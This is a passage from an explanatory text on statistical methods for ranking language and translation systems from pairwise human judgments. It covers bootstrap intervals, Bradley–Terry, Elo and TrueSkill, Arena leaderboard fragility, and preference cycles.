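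5. For each system, use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its scores as the ends of a 95% interval.

To compare two systems, researchers can subtract one score from the other in every repetition and take the percentiles of the differences. This automatically accounts for the correlation between the two scores.

Resampling whole workers matters because one person's judgments are correlated. In the earlier example, where three workers with different tastes made 300 judgments, the true standard error of the win rate was 0.064. Resampling individual judgments would give about 0.028, as if 300 people had each judged once. Resampling whole workers keeps each person's judgments together, although three workers are too few for a reliable estimate.

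The same argument applies to prompts. If the worked example used the same 100 prompts for every pair, one bad text from A could lose to B, C and R. Those three losses have a common cause, so they should enter or leave a resample together. When both workers and prompts recur, a simple precaution is to run the bootstrap twice, once resampling whole workers and once resampling whole prompts, and report the wider interval.

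Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk checked the method against 10,000 simulated experiments with known scores. The bootstrap intervals had the right width on average, but those from a single experiment could be much too wide or too narrow, especially with few observers. If a system has only one or two losses, some resamples will contain none, and its score in those resamples will be infinite unless the researchers use one of the remedies for unanimous results.

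### Clusters instead of a strict order

A ranked list gives every system its own place, even when the data can't separate it from its neighbours. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) calls a strict order "somewhat bogus", partly because many entries in that year's translation contest used similar technology, and groups the systems into clusters instead. The contest's organisers ranked the systems in 1,000 bootstrap samples and discarded each system's 25 best and 25 worst ranks. The remaining ranks gave each system a range, and the organisers drew a line between clusters wherever the ranges on either side did not overlap.

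The number of clusters varied by language pair. For English to Russian, ten systems formed nine clusters, so the order was almost complete. For Russian to English, eight systems shared third place.

Two systems in the same cluster can still differ in quality. If A's range overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, all three share a cluster, even if A is clearly better than C. Readers comparing a particular pair still need the test of the difference between the two systems.

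Chatbot Arena has used a simpler rule, in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). This rule compares separate intervals, so it has the drawback described above. In the worked example with R at zero, it would put B and C in joint second place, although the test of the difference clearly separates them.

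### Which pairs to compare

Researchers don't have to compare every pair, but the comparisons must link all the systems, directly or through others. If few judgments connect two groups of systems, the distances between the groups will be imprecise. With only 20 connecting judgments, every such distance has a standard error of at least 0.28, however many judgments there are within each group.

Leaderboards can lose links between models as old ones disappear. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Chatbot Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. New models are then rarely or never paired with the old ones, so comparisons between the two depend on the models that remain.

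Comparisons between closely matched systems are the most informative, so researchers may want to compare only systems that are next to each other in the ranking. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated this with five competitors, each with a 75% chance of beating the next. The scores varied less than when all ten pairs were compared with the same number of judgments, and were similarly accurate.

This design requires a good guess at the order beforehand, and it works best when the competitors are far apart. If all five are nearly equal, the distant pairs are just as informative as the neighbouring ones. Errors also add up along the chain, so the distance between the first and last competitors has twice the standard error it would have if the researchers spread the same number of judgments over all ten pairs.

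#### Letting early results guide later comparisons

When the order of the systems is unknown, a program can learn it during the study. In *Active Evaluation* (2022), Mohankumar and Khapra tested 13 algorithms that use the results so far to choose the next pair of systems to compare. Such algorithms use fewer judgments on systems that are unlikely to be the best. The tests used human judgments from 13 earlier evaluations of translations, summaries and other texts. For each algorithm, they counted how many judgments it needed to correctly identify the best system in at least 190 of 200 runs.

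The most efficient algorithm, RMED, needed 80% fewer judgments on average than comparing all pairs equally often. Mohankumar and Khapra then added automatic measures of text quality. Their program used these measures to eliminate weak systems in advance and asked people only when the measure was uncertain. With a measure trained on human preferences, this saved a further 90% or so of the remaining judgments. The table shows some of the results:

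| Task | Systems | All pairs equally | RMED | RMED with the trained measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-to-English translation | 9 | 19,479 | 2,028 | 721 |
| Grammar correction | 13 | 61,369 | 9,364 | 782 |
| Sentences written from data | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 | 40 |
| Paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 2,247 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 | – |

The last column has no figure for the summaries because the automatic measures predicted people's choices worse than chance. A poor measure can increase the work, since correcting its mistakes takes more human judgments. Mohankumar and Khapra recommend checking the measure against a few human judgments first.

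These savings apply only to finding the best system. Ranking the rest takes more judgments, because the algorithm compares the weaker systems less often. The researchers also knew which system was best when they measured the savings, so they could see when the algorithm had settled on it. Someone running a new study has to decide when to stop without that knowledge.

Researchers can also choose the prompts. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) started with prompts on which the models' word probabilities suggested very different answers. In the top fifth of prompts chosen this way, ties were up to 54% less common than in a random sample. However, the resulting scores describe performance on prompts that separate the models, which may differ from those users typically write.

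A third approach saves labour by giving careless workers less weight. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each worker answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise picks at random. Their method, BBQ, estimates each worker's q along with the scores. They report that it converges faster and gives more stable rankings than two earlier methods. In a comparison of compressed images judged by unscreened workers, only BBQ correctly ranked the uncompressed original first. The benefit depends on how much the workers differ in reliability, and the method may give too little weight to careful workers with unusual tastes.

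#### The bias from stopping early

Adaptive studies can exaggerate differences if researchers stop as soon as one system is significantly ahead. Suppose a system's true win rate is 55%. After 100 judgments, its lead is significant only if its observed win rate is about 60% or more, so any study that stops at that point because the system is significantly ahead overstates its lead. Repeated checking also produces false winners. If two systems are equally good and a researcher tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of declaring a winner at some point is about 19%.

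Choosing pairs adaptively can bias the scores too. If a program drops a system after an unlucky start, no later judgments correct its low score. A system with a lucky start gets more judgments, which tend to bring its score back down. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't account for this bias because it resamples the judgments as if early results had no effect on which pairs were chosen. Aczel and colleagues advise caution about their own bootstrap results on two adaptively collected datasets. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using a stopping rule designed for repeated checks, then scoring the remaining systems again with a fixed number of new judgments.

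### What the intervals leave out

An interval measures random error but not bias. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new source, partly to narrow its intervals. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms for both biases to its statistical model, without which the new votes would have narrowed the intervals around biased scores.

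#### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top of a ranking. Their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the scores to confirm that the order has changed. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two moved one version of GPT-4 from first place to second, behind another version. In both votes, the version that had been second had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large influence because they are very unlikely given the models' scores.

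Other rankings were less fragile:

| Votes | Number removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Basing ranks on intervals didn't remove the problem. Under Chatbot Arena's interval rule, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

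These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and it never changed in the other sets. The two-vote result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied.

Removing a small share of the judgments can erase even a statistically significant lead, but this is less alarming than it looks. If one system wins 5,100 of 10,000 judgments against another, its lead is two standard errors, yet removing 200 of its wins, or 2% of the judgments, would erase it. With a million judgments, removing just 0.2% would erase a lead of two standard errors. Having far fewer votes may therefore help explain why MT-bench seems so robust. Huang and colleagues credit its expert judges and carefully written questions, but also find that larger gaps between scores make a ranking harder to change. Their method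 is most useful for finding the decisive votes, so that researchers can check whether those votes came from careless workers or odd prompts.

#### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can submit several versions of a model, see their scores and publish only the highest. Suppose ten identical copies are scored independently, each with a standard error of 0.09. The highest score will be about 0.14 too high on average, and its interval won't reflect this bias because it is calculated as if the winner were the only entry.

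Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena allowed private tests of this kind. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. To test the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

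*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports simulations of the advantage, but the results are inconsistent: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. In its own simulation, based on real votes, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping intervals. The 17-point difference between them is only slightly more than one standard error, so it is ordinary noise, but a developer who publishes the better score still benefits from it.

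The size of the advantage depends on the number of votes. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. At that precision, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high. With 3,000 votes per model, the errors are smaller and LMArena's figure is plausible.

LMArena also distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the chosen variant is better in general. But a developer who picks from many variants may find the one that best suits Arena's voters, and new votes from the same kind of people would not show whether it is better in general. Developers who test fewer variants are also at a disadvantage, though LMArena says that anyone may submit as many as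 its capacity allows.

New votes remove the part due to luck. If a model keeps 3,000 votes from before its selection and gains 3,000 afterwards, the bias falls by about half. Using only the later votes eliminates it. Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows developers to test several private variants, but Arena labels such a model's score preliminary until the model has enough new votes from after its release.

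## Bradley–Terry, Elo and TrueSkill beside Thurstone's model

Few current rankings of text systems use Thurstone's normal curve. Arena calculates its chatbot scores with the Bradley–Terry model, and other evaluations use Elo from chess or TrueSkill from video games. All three share Case V's main assumption that each system has a single score and the difference between two scores determines how often one system beats the other. They differ in the curve that converts this difference into a probability, or in whether they process the judgments together or one at a time.

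### A slightly different curve

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives the probability that system i beats system j as

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ(i) − μ(j)) / b)),

where b sets the unit. This is the logistic curve, which has almost the same S shape as Φ. The story behind it can stay the same too. Each text makes a varying impression and the worker picks the better one, but the impressions now follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve. To turn a win rate into a distance, researchers use

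μ(i) − μ(j) = b × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of winning. A win rate of 75%, for example, means odds of 3 to 1.

Researchers have to match the units of the two models before comparing their distances. Tsukida and Gupta give both curves the same variance, which makes b equal to √3/π, or 0.551. Another option is to choose b so that both models give the same distance for a 75% win rate, which makes b equal to 0.614.

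| Win rate | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry, equal variance | Bradley–Terry, matched at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 84% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.39 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 3.81 | 4.24 |

With equal variances, the Bradley–Terry distances for the first three win rates are about a tenth smaller than Thurstone's. Most of this gap is a difference in units, since it nearly disappears when the models are scaled to agree at a 75% win rate. In lopsided contests, the models still differ under either scaling. The logistic curve has heavier tails, so Bradley–Terry predicts more upsets at large leads, and a win rate of 98% or more corresponds to a larger lead.

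The worked example with systems A, B and C and the references R has no win rate above 84%, so the choice of curve should hardly matter. Averaging the Bradley–Terry distances, scaled to match Thurstone's at a 75% win rate, puts the three systems at −0.90, −0.59 and −0.27, compared with −0.89, −0.59 and −0.27 under Thurstone's model.

Finding out which curve is right would take a lot of data. Suppose one system beats a second 84% of the time, and the second beats a third 84% of the time. Odds multiply under the Bradley–Terry model, so the first should beat the third with odds of 5.25 × 5.25 = 27.6 to 1, or 96.5% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 97.7%. Even a researcher who knew the two 84% rates exactly would need more than 800 judgments between the first and third systems to tell these predictions apart.

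Upsets also affect the scores differently under the two models. If a system with a lead of 3 loses a judgment, the loss pulls the two scores together about 1.8 times as strongly under Thurstone's model as under Bradley–Terry with equal variance. As the lead grows, the pull keeps growing under Thurstone's model but levels off under Bradley–Terry. This is a modest argument for the logistic curve when some workers click at random.

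Tsukida and Gupta also compared the two models in the simulation described earlier, measuring the errors in the estimated distances and predicted win rates. When the competitors were close in quality, Bradley–Terry did slightly better, even though the simulated judgments came from Thurstone's model. They attribute this to the logistic curve's steeper slope in the middle, which produces slightly smaller distances. Smaller distances help when most of the observed gaps are noise, so the result probably reflects the choice of b more than the shape of the curve. Tsukida and Gupta conclude that the two models give very similar results. Bradley–Terry used to be easier to compute, but the difference hardly matters on a modern computer.

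### Elo and the order of the games

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his system for chess players, whose ratings have to change after every game. Elo ratings normally use a logistic curve on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

expected result for i = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating(i) − rating(j)) / 400)).

After each game, i's rating changes by

K × (actual result − expected result),

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. K is a fixed step size, often 32 in chess. If two players are level, the winner gains 16 points. A player whom the formula gives a 90% chance gains only 3 points for winning and loses 29 for losing.

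Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons because each update starts from the current ratings. Suppose two systems start with equal ratings and each wins ten of their 20 comparisons. With K at 32, if the first system wins the first ten and loses the last ten, it finishes about 130 points behind. The formula would then give it a 32% chance of winning the next comparison, although it has won half so far. If it loses the first ten and wins the last ten, it finishes about 130 points ahead.

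Lowering the step K to 4 reduces the gap left by the same sequence to only about 4 points, but the ratings take much longer to reach the right level. They never settle completely with any fixed step. With K at 32, the gap between two equal systems would keep fluctuating by roughly 75 points around zero, however many judgments the researchers collected.

Favouring recent games makes sense for chess players because people improve and decline. A text system with fixed settings does not change, so the first judgment of its output is as informative as the last. Maximum likelihood uses only the count matrix, which does not depend on the order of the judgments. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) state formally in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that, if true scores exist, a fit to all the data converges to them, but step-by-step updates do not.

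The website Chatbot Arena began in 2023 with Elo ratings and switched to a Bradley–Terry fit that December for much the same reason.

### TrueSkill: a step size that shrinks

Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. It also updates after every result, but its underlying model is Thurstone's, with normally distributed performances. For each system, TrueSkill keeps a current estimate of the score, m(i), and the uncertainty of that estimate, s(i), which together define a normal distribution over possible scores.

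Suppose system i beats system j and ties aren't allowed. The program first calculates

c² = 2β² + s(i)² + s(j)²,

where β is the spread of a single performance, and then the expected lead in units of c:

t = (m(i) − m(j)) / c.

The surprise is v = φ(t) / Φ(t), the height of the normal curve at t divided by the probability of the result. The winner's estimate rises by v × s(i)² / c, and the loser's falls by v × s(j)² / c. Each uncertainty shrinks as well. For the winner, s(i)² is multiplied by

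1 − v × (v + t) × s(i)² / c².

In units where 2β² is 1, one judgment between two systems with equal estimates and uncertainties of 1 moves each estimate by 0.46 and reduces each uncertainty to 0.89. If one system is 2 ahead instead, the estimates move by only 0.14 when it wins but by 0.95 when it loses. After many judgments, when both uncertainties have fallen to 0.1, a result between level systems moves each estimate by less than 0.01. TrueSkill's steps therefore get smaller as evidence accumulates, unlike Elo's.

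The order of the judgments still affects TrueSkill's scores a little. The exact belief about a system's skill after a judgment is not quite a normal curve, so TrueSkill replaces it with the normal curve that has the same mean and variance, and the small errors this introduces depend on the order. The gaming version also deliberately gives more weight to recent matches. When Sakaguchi and colleagues adapted TrueSkill to translation, they switched off the setting that lets skills drift over time and made β larger for larger sets of judgments so that the order would matter less.

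### Testing the models on translations

By 2012, the organisers of the WMT translation contest had tried several ways of turning judgments into rankings. Their original score was the share of comparisons that a system won or tied. Hopkins and May recount the objection that entering a copy of a system could raise its score. If two different systems are equally good and a third of their comparisons end in ties, both score 2/3. If someone enters a second copy of one of them, the two copies always tie with each other, which raises their expected scores to 5/6. The organisers dropped ties from the score, but critics objected to that as well, and the 2012 contest published five different rankings for English to German.

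Hopkins and May proposed that every ranking method should predict the probability of a win, a loss and a tie for each pair of systems, so that researchers could check the predictions against judgments the method had not seen. They proposed this because arguments about examples could not settle which ranking to trust. Even knowing the true order would not be enough, because placing a mediocre system above an outstanding one is a worse mistake than swapping two near-equals, and a list of ranks doesn't show which kind of mistake it contains.

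They scored the predictions by perplexity:

2^(−average of log₂ q),

where q is the probability that the model gave to the answer the judge actually chose. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely answers the model is hesitating between. Giving each of the three answers a probability of one third yields a perplexity of 3, and lower is better.

Hopkins and May's main candidate was the Thurstone-type model described earlier, which estimates a mean ability for each system. A second version replaced the normal curves with a few discrete levels of quality. The simpler models included one that estimated each pair of systems separately, without using their results against other systems, and several that gave each system an overall rate of wins, losses and ties regardless of its opponents. Hopkins and May fitted each model to between 100 and 3,200 comparisons and tested it on at least 2,000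 others.

On the 2010 and 2011 contests, the two ability models predicted best, and the version with normal curves improved fastest and reached the lowest perplexity. On the 2012 contest, from which the organisers had removed the human references, two of the models based on overall rates did practically as well. References beat almost everything, so a system that was often compared with them looked worse than it was unless the model took its opponents into account. This correction matters much less when the competitors are close in quality and face similar opponents.

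The ability model's clearest advantage was that careless judging harmed it less. Hopkins and May fitted models to unfiltered crowd judgments from 2010, in which two workers agreed only 46.6% of the time, and tested them on the same comparisons as before. One of the models based on overall rates did much worse with this noisy data. The ability model with normal curves, fitted to the crowd judgments, did nearly as well as that simpler model had done with expert judgments.

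Many of the models improved little after about 1,000 comparisons, and Hopkins and May conclude that contests could collect far fewer than the usual 5,000 to 20,000 per language direction. Fewer are enough for prediction, because a few hundred judgments separate good systems from bad ones, and the outcomes for the remaining close pairs are nearly random anyway. Putting those close pairs in the right order takes many more comparisons. In the 2011 English-to-Czech contest, three disputed systems were so close under the model that any order among them was essentially arbitrary.

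#### How much better was TrueSkill?

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared TrueSkill with the ability model and with "expected wins", the official method in 2012 and 2013. Expected wins leaves out ties, calculates a system's win rate against each opponent, and averages these rates. They used judgments from the 2013 contest in ten language pairs and measured how often each method correctly predicted a win, loss or tie in 2,000 judgments by researchers.

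| Judgments used to fit the model | Expected wins | Ability model | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, all judges | 46.5% | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| 1,600, all judges | 47.9% | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| 6,400, all judges | 48.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| 400, researchers only | 46.0% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| 1,600, researchers only | 48.1% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| 6,400, researchers only | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

No method could score above 52.5%, because each had to make the same prediction for every sentence translated by a given pair of systems. TrueSkill scored highest in every row, but by small margins. Its lead over the ability model was 2.1 percentage points with 400 researcher judgments and 0.1 points with 6,400.

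Part of that lead may come from how the comparisons were chosen rather than from the model. The other two methods learned from randomly drawn comparisons, while TrueSkill selected its own. It picked a system with an uncertain estimate, then drew an opponent with a probability proportional to e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two current estimates. Early choices were spread over all pairs, but by the last fifth, most were between closely matched systems. The experiment does not show how the ability model would have done with the same comparisons.

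Perplexity gave a different order. The two models were about equal when trained on judgments from all the judges, and the ability model did better when trained only on those from researchers. Sakaguchi and colleagues consider accuracy more important, but accuracy depends only on which answer a model gives the highest probability, so a predicted win rate of 51% counts the same as one of 90%. Perplexity is the more relevant test for scores whose distances are meant to correspond to win rates.

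In practice, TrueSkill needed fewer judgments. For French to English, it put the 13 systems in the same order with 1,000 judgments as with 25,000, and it split them into more clusters than the other methods did with the same amount of data. The official evaluation had used 80,000 judgments to produce eight clusters. TrueSkill reduced the number of judgments by about two-thirds, but this figure is approximate because the number of clusters also depends on how researchers calculate each system's range of ranks.

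In the same experiments, Sakaguchi and colleagues fed rankings of five translations into TrueSkill as five-player games. With 400 pairwise results, accuracy was 47.9% when the results came from separate two-way comparisons and 45.9% when they came from 40 rankings of five. At 6,400 results the two accuracies were equal. The gap at 400 results fits the earlier point that the ten results from one screen are not ten independent judgments.

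### TrueSkill with expert judges

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) used TrueSkill to rank ten tools that build websites and apps from written prompts. Each tool produced a design for each of 30 prompts. The 194 judges were mostly designers, developers and researchers. In each comparison, a judge had to view two designs in full, shown in random positions without the tools' names. The judge then chose the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client, and could not declare a tie.

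Every tool started each prompt with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33, and its published score is the average of its 30 final estimates. After 4,075 judgments, Orchids led with 30.12, followed by Figma Make with 27.46, and Replit was last with 20.95. Figma Make received shortened prompts because it accepts only 500 characters. Base44 won 47.4% of its comparisons and Magic Patterns 47.0%, yet Magic Patterns scored higher, 24.23 against 23.47. This can happen because the program did not pair tools evenly and TrueSkill adjusts for opponents' strength, though these differences are well within the noise.

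The published margins of error look too wide. Orchids' interval runs from 26.61 to 33.55 and overlaps most of its rivals'. But each tool took part in about 815 comparisons. Orchids won 67.5% of its comparisons and Figma Make won 57.1%, a difference of roughly four standard errors if the judgments are independent. The published uncertainties are about 1.7, which is what TrueSkill's usual settings would give for a tool on a single prompt, after about 27 comparisons. The average of 30 such estimates should have an uncertainty nearer 0.3, not counting variation from the choice of prompts. Jung and colleagues are probably right that Orchids is ahead, although their intervals don't show it.

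### From a vote to a score on Arena

The largest collection of pairwise judgments of text belongs to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, whose voters are not recruited workers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can vote as often as they like, and voters include students, AI enthusiasts, researchers, developers and everyday users. The site reveals the two models' names only after the vote. Arena does not count votes cast after voters learn the names, or votes from the mode in which voters choose the models.

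Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The prompts in these comparisons are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding.

Arena then limits how many copies it keeps of prompts that many people repeat, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (fewer than 4% of the total) and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

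The remaining votes go into a Bradley–Terry fit with two additions. One gives less weight to pairings that occur often. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems on withheld votes. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, was the most consistent. An uneven spread would do little harm if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. When it isn't, the most frequent pairings influence the scores most, and reweighting limits this. Arena introduced its current weights in July 2025 and acknowledges that they widen the margins of error.

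The other addition separates style from content. A term for differences in length and formatting enters the formula beside the difference in scores:

log-odds of i winning = score(i) − score(j) + g × (style of i − style of j),

where the fit estimates g, the effect of style, together with the scores. When Arena first tried this, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

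Arena multiplies each fitted score by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant to get the published number. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, as in chess. On this scale, with the references set at 1,000, systems A, B and C from the worked example would score about 745, 832 and 923.

The table for everyday chat that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points. These are the win rates that the formula predicts for it against some of the others, when style is equal:

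| Opponent | Score | Gap | Predicted win rate of Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 20 | 52.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

A lead of 7 points means winning 51 of every 100 votes instead of 50. By Lee's rule of thumb, a study would need about 26,000 direct comparisons to detect it reliably. In a slightly earlier version of the table, Arena gave the leader 1,526 points with a margin of ±10, based on 4,273 votes, and the runner-up 1,522 with a margin of ±5, based on 20,779.

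Arena now shows a range of ranks beside each model's position. The best rank in the range follows the site's earlier interval rule. The worst is the rank the model would have if its true score were at the bottom of its interval and every other model's were at the top. The top two models each had a range from first to third, and the third-placed model, with 1,511 points, had a range from first to eighth.

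## When one scale does not fit the preferences

Under Thurstone's model, the distances between systems must be additive, and researchers can test whether they are. If system i wins 60% of its judgments against j, and j wins 70% against k, then i should win 78% against k.

This condition is demanding, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) lists some weaker ones. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that i win at least half of its judgments against k. Strong stochastic transitivity requires i to win at least 70% of them, the higher of the other two rates. A win rate of 71% would satisfy both and still contradict Thurstone's model.

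### Testing the fit

Mosteller published a test for Case V in 1951. It compares the observed win rates with those predicted from the fitted scores:

1. Convert every observed and predicted win rate p into an angle, θ = arcsin √p, measured in degrees.
2. Square the difference between the two angles for each pair, and add up the squares.
3. Divide the total by 821/n, where n is the number of judgments per pair.
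4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with (k−1)(k−2)/2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of competitors.

The angles are needed because a win rate near 50% varies more by chance than one near 90%, while the variance of an angle is about 821/n at either win rate.

In the worked example with systems A, B, C and the references R, the largest mismatch was in C's win rate against A, which was 70% against a predicted 73.4%, or 56.8 and 59.0 degrees as angles. The six squared differences between angles add up to 12.1, and dividing by 8.21 gives 1.5. With three degrees of freedom, the test rejects the model at the 5% level only if the value is above 7.8, so the model passes. Chance alone would produce a value above 1.5 in about 69% of studies.

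In a small study, passing the test is only weak evidence that the model fits. Mosteller considered three nearly equal competitors with 48 judgments per pair. If one win rate is 12.5 percentage points away from what the other two imply, the test rejects the model only 16% of the time, compared with 5% when the model is true. By the same formula, 1,000 judgments per pair give an even chance of detecting an error of just over five percentage points. The test is also poor at detecting non-normal distributions, and it can miss a competitor that has an unusual spread and a score near the average.

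The model can also fit more closely than random variation should allow. Mosteller tried the test on the 1948 American League baseball season and found good agreement, but in further baseball data the agreement was usually too close. He suspected that home advantage was the cause. A team that wins 75% of its home games and 25% of its away games wins half overall, but its results vary less than those of a team with an even chance in every game. Similarly, if workers favour the text on one side, showing each text equally often on both sides reduces the variation in results, though usually by less.

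#### A good fit is not evidence of quality

Scores can fit the preferences perfectly without measuring quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that pairwise preferences cannot distinguish a consistent taste for a format from quality. Suppose three systems have true qualities of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, but workers also like long answers, which adds 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The scores become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The distances between them are additive, so the test detects no misfit, but the scores rank the systems in reverse order of quality.

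When the fit is poor, the ranking can contradict the results it summarises. Xing gives an example in which the better system wins every contest but the fitted scores are still in the wrong order. The same happens with Thurstone's row averages if system i wins 54% of its judgments against each of j and k, while j wins 69% against k. The averages are 0.07 for i, 0.13 for j and −0.20 for k, so j ranks first although i beat both of the others.

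### Cycles

The most striking failure is a cycle, in which one system beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. This can happen when different contests turn on different qualities. Here are three invented systems, graded from 1 to 5:

| System | Accuracy | Style | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| M | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose workers judge each pair of systems on the criterion where the two differ most. K then beats L on accuracy, L beats M on style, and M beats K on brevity. If each winner gets 70% of the judgments, Thurstone's model gives all three systems the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair. Workers who instead chose the system ahead on more criteria would produce the opposite cycle. For example, L would beat K because it is ahead on both style and brevity.

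Cycles of the second kind are easy to find among automatic measures. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared pairs of language models by a vote among three measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle. The paper tried every combination of three from a list of six measures, so the result shows that such cycles exist but gives little indication of how common they are.

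A cycle can also appear when every worker is consistent. If a third of workers rank the systems K, L, M, another third L, M, K, and the rest M, K, L, then two-thirds prefer K to L, two-thirds L to M, and two-thirds M to K.

#### Cycles caused by noise

Many observed cycles arise by chance. If three systems are equally good, each comparison between two of them is a coin toss. The three comparisons then have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles. Ten equally good systems form 120 groups of three, so about 30 of these groups would form cycles.

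In *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, Lopez (2012) looked for cycles in 25 ranking tasks from the 2010 and 2011 WMT translation contests. Only nine tasks had none, and eight of those had two to eight systems. For each task, Lopez found the order that contradicted the fewest judgments. The worst case was French to English in 2010, where even the best order of the 24 systems went against the majority in 24 pairs. Lopez concluded that there was no sensible way to rank them.

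Most of these conflicts were probably noise. The margin was a single vote in 11 of the 24 pairs and never more than six. Workers had judged each pair fewer than 30 times on average, so chance alone would typically shift the margin by four or five votes. Lopez's results are good evidence that the contest could not support a complete ranking, but they don't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

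A fresh set of judgments can distinguish stable cycles from those caused by noise, which tend to disappear. Counting cycles is a weak test for lack of fit. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, simulated 30 competitors whose true preferences included two overlapping cycles, with ten comparisons per pair. The classic count of cycles detected the lack of fit in 8% of simulations, while a test that adds up the squared mismatches over all pairs detected it in 82%. The simulated comparisons recorded how large each win was, so the figures would differ for comparisons that record only the winner.

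Most people seem consistent in their own choices. Maydeu-Olivares reports in *Limited Information Estimation and Testing of Thurstonian Models for Paired Comparison Data* that in almost every application with similar objects, such as competing products, over 85% of people had no cycles in their answers. The rate of cycles varies among language models used as judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, it was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

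### Related models on Chatbot Arena

If log-odds were distances on a single scale, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A would sum to zero. Chatbot Arena has enough votes to test this, and Xing found that the sums differ from zero by more than chance would explain. This can happen without a cycle, for example when A beats both B and C, but by margins inconsistent with the margin between B and C.

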